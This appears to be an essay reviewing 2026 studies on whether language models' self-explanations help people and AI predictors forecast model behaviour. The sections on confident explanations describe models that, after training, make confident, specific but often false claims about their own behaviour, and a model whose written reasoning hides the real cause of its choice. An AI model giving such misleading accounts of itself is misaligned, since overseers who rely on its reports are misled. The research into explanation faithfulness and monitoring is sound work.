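In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, by then an old model, would answer yes/no questions that needed some general knowledge. The study used 50 starting questions, each with seven follow-ups. Participants made predictions with and without GPT-4's explanation, each time rating their confidence from 1 to 5 and writing down their reasoning.

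With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or one more correct prediction for every 50 questions. NSG was about 0.05. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample was too small to measure small effects well. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38, though part of that rise may have come from seeing the question again.

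The participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up. For example, one participant used an explanation's mention of a programme of free and cheap school lunches for eligible pupils to work out what GPT-4 would answer about whether pupils were guaranteed lunch. Explanations seem not to have helped when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't covered. Some were persuasive but irrelevant. One participant noted that an explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how a plausible detail can lead someone to abandon a correct prediction.

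The confidence result fits other evidence. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people read the instructions that set up a chatbot and predicted scores for its behaviour. They predicted poorly, and did even worse after talking to the chatbot for ten minutes. Confidence rose significantly only among those who hadn't seen a display of the chatbot's internal activity.

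### The follow-up question decides much of the result

Three language models each wrote one of Hong and Roth's seven follow-ups. Each of the other four came from a different fixed kind of change, such as turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?", or replacing "car" with "sports car" in a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car. The table shows how often people correctly predicted GPT-4's answer.

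| Kind of follow-up | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Background assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Supporting fact added | 76% | 82% |
| Key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity word changed | 82% | 84% |

If Hong and Roth had used only follow-ups with an added fact, they would have found an NSG of 0.25. If they had used only GPT-3.5's follow-ups, they would have found that explanations were slightly harmful. Each row covers just 100 questions, so the differences between the gains are uncertain. The differences in difficulty are much clearer. When a follow-up reversed an assumption, people did worse than a coin toss, with or without an explanation.

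Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that the choice of follow-up had an even larger effect. They trained language models to write reasoning that would help another model predict their answers to follow-up questions. In one version, they planted a cue in the original question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and the follow-up was the same question without the cue. Training raised the predictor's score by 35 points. In the other version, a language model wrote varied follow-ups, for example by changing "most" to "least", and training raised accuracy by only 2 points.

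The two scores aren't directly comparable. For the cues, Hase and Potts used

score = √(recall × specificity),

where recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the predictor identified, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly judged the cue hadn't changed. The varied follow-ups were also hard by design, since Hase and Potts kept only those where the predictor and the model disagreed about the right answer. But the tasks differ in a more basic way too. A planted cue gives the model one obvious thing to report, whereas a varied follow-up might depend on anything in its reasoning. Even with cues, the improvement didn't carry over from those that favoured an answer to those that argued against one.

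A follow-up question can also be too remote from the original one. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model that answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. To predict whether it will also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, someone has to know what weight the model will give for the bill. A wrong prediction could come from not knowing that weight, so it would not show whether the model actually compares weights.

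Most of these tests allow only two answers. Limpijankit and colleagues extended the method to longer texts, where nobody could predict the exact wording. They broke each explanation into small pieces of information and checked how many reappeared in the model's next output. For news summaries, 81% to 89% did, depending on the type of explanation, compared with 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. Summaries may have scored higher partly because they are more predictable. An explanation that a summary should include the key event will nearly always look accurate, and without a baseline we can't tell how much anyone learned from it.

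### Predictors that bypass the explanation

An AI predictor may do well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how other models would classify texts, for instance by the emotion a comment expressed. They chose the texts so that the classifier labelled half of them correctly. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%.

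On several sets of texts, predictors scored over 70% after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's decisions. To score 70%, a predictor that matches all the classifier's correct answers must also match 40% of its mistakes. Predictors presumably reproduce these mistakes because the same texts are hard for both to classify. Explanations usually improved the scores, but only a little.

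The content of an explanation also mattered less than one would hope. In one task, the classifier used biographies to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons. For dentists, one method mainly showed that academic words, such as "professor" and "faculty", counted against the class, while another showed that dental words counted in its favour. Predictors averaged 71.2% with either method. Poché and colleagues think the predictors mostly classified the texts for themselves, but don't claim to have shown that the predictors ignored the explanations entirely. Explanations made the clearest difference with classes that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

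One remedy is to hide the class names, so that the predictor has to choose between labels such as "Class 0" and "Class 1". Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a new shortcut. They wrote explanations that only associated Class 0 with the word "surgeon". These contained no information about how the classifier worked, but they beat every real method they tested.

A second paper by Hong and Roth, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), also suggests that explanations often help by revealing information about the task. An AI predictor had to guess how small language models would answer questions about a passage. Reading a model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, while a short justification written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. Naming the single word that had most influenced the answer made almost no difference.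 Much of the benefit of reading a model's reasoning remained when the predictor had to predict a different model's answers. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points for Llama 3 itself and by an average of 18 for the other models, so about three-quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama 3.

### Confident explanations that were wrong

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for surprising behaviour in language models' replies to ordinary requests, then edited the requests to find the causes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a line of code that multiplies a random fraction by a number called max, rounds down, and adds a number called min. With max set to 10 and min to 2, the result lies between 2 and 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers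 renamed the two numbers a and b.

Each experiment like this raises the question of whether the edit would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave such questions to a strong AI predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, which could read the original exchange. Given one edit that had changed Gemma's behaviour and one that hadn't, it would rank the first as more likely to change it about 81% of the time. Three tools for reading Gemma's internal activity didn't improve on this. One of them describes the activity in words. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. On Dellsén's account, a person needs to grasp that causal connection to understand the behaviour.

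The researchers then trained two models on the results of thousands of these experiments. Training them to answer yes or no on whether an edit would change their behaviour improved their predictions greatly, even on kinds of requests that weren't in the training data, and they did about as well as Opus. When the researchers trained them to explain their behaviour in full, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. The models had learned to make confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, but many were wrong. Strong predictors could already do well from the original exchange, so believing a false explanation could hurt them more.

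The untrained models' explanations did not help predictors either, which conflicts with Mayne and colleagues' positive result. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the tasks, because explaining a classification based on a few listed facts is probably easier than explaining an odd mistake in an open-ended conversation. They also found no sign that models had special knowledge of themselves, since a different model trained on the same data predicted a model's behaviour just as well as the model itself did.

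Even a reasonable explanation can leave out the main cause. Another model, Qwen3-8B, had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, explaining in its written reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from first on the list to last, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts, about the rate expected from choosing two shows at random. Anyone who believed the written reasoning would have predicted that the move would make no difference.

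### What AI predictors show about people

Researchers use AI predictors because testing people is slow and expensive. If AI predictors behaved like people, the large studies would also show how well explanations work for people. Hong and Roth's first study gives reason to doubt that they do. Their weaker AI predictor gained about 31 percentage points on average from explanations and their stronger one about 15, while people gained 2. Part of this gap may come from differences in the test. The AI averages covered more models and questions, and the researchers tracked how often the AI predictors guessed at all, so some of the gain may come from attempting more questions. But on the questions that people had answered, an AI predictor's individual predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two coin flips.

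A good result with an AI predictor shows that the explanation, perhaps combined with what the predictor already knew, contained useful information. People may still miss that information, lack the knowledge to apply it, or focus on a more persuasive detail. A bad result doesn't rule out that the explanation would help people. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, the same explanations helped some predictors and misled others, and it isn't obvious which of them a typical person resembles.

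AI predictors are the right ones to test when an AI system will be the reader. Hase and Potts point out that developers already use language models to monitor other models' written reasoning for safety problems. Such a monitor only needs to predict well, but its success doesn't give the people who rely on it any understanding of the monitored model.

### Prediction and the five tests

Of the five tests of understanding, prediction studies best match the first two, but they cover both only partly. The first test is whether a person can predict behaviour in outline. Most of these studies instead test predictions of a single answer to a question that closely resembles one already answered. Someone might correctly predict that a model will change its diagnosis when a patient's age changes from 45 to 65, without being able to describe how it generally treats age. Limpijankit and colleagues' method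 comes nearer to an outline, because it tests predictions of what a summary will contain, not how it will be worded.

The second test is to predict what would happen if things were different. The studies change only the input. They do not test predictions about what the model would do if part of it were missing or altered, so someone who confused the two programs that add three numbers in different orders would still pass.

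The tests measure little of the other three abilities. Predictors receive an explanation and don't have to produce one. Researchers could instead ask people to write explanations, then measure whether these help others predict. The studies don't ask anyone to modify a model, although a user who knows that renaming max and min will prevent Gemma's mistake can at least change her request sensibly. Accuracy alone also can't show whether people know when their explanation stops holding. Researchers would have to check whether people were less confident about the predictions they got wrong. On average, explanations in Hong and Roth's study raised confidence by more than a point without making people much more accurate, which is discouraging.

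A person could also predict well without understanding the model. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, someone who knows the subject can predict 95% of its answers while knowing nothing about the model. If most follow-ups leave the answer unchanged, someone can predict well by repeating the first answer. A person can also get the right predictions from a source such as the table of remainders or an oracle.

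NSG partly corrects for such shortcuts, because a predictor can use them both with and without the explanation. But it measures how much the explanation helps rather than how well the person understands the model. An expert who correctly predicts 95% of answers with and without the explanation gets an NSG of zero, while a beginner who improves from 50% to 60% gets 0.2, even though the expert probably understands the model much better.

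Popowski and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, compared each participant's mental model of an algorithm with what the algorithm was designed to do. Participants whose mental model matched completely were 97.5% accurate on average in predicting its behaviour. But 8% of all participants scored 80% or more with a mental model that matched poorly or not at all. For algorithms like those in the study, a low score is therefore good evidence that a person misunderstands the algorithm, while a high score is less conclusive evidence that they understand it. For a language model that answers inconsistently, even a low score can be misleading, because nobody could predict its answers perfectly.

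Testers can make a high score more informative by choosing questions on which the shortcuts fail. Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases the model gets wrong, so that knowing the right answer helps less. Testers can also ask about something other than the answer, such as running time. Someone who predicts the remainder program's answers by doing division, for example, has no good way to say how much longer the program will take when a is a thousand times larger.
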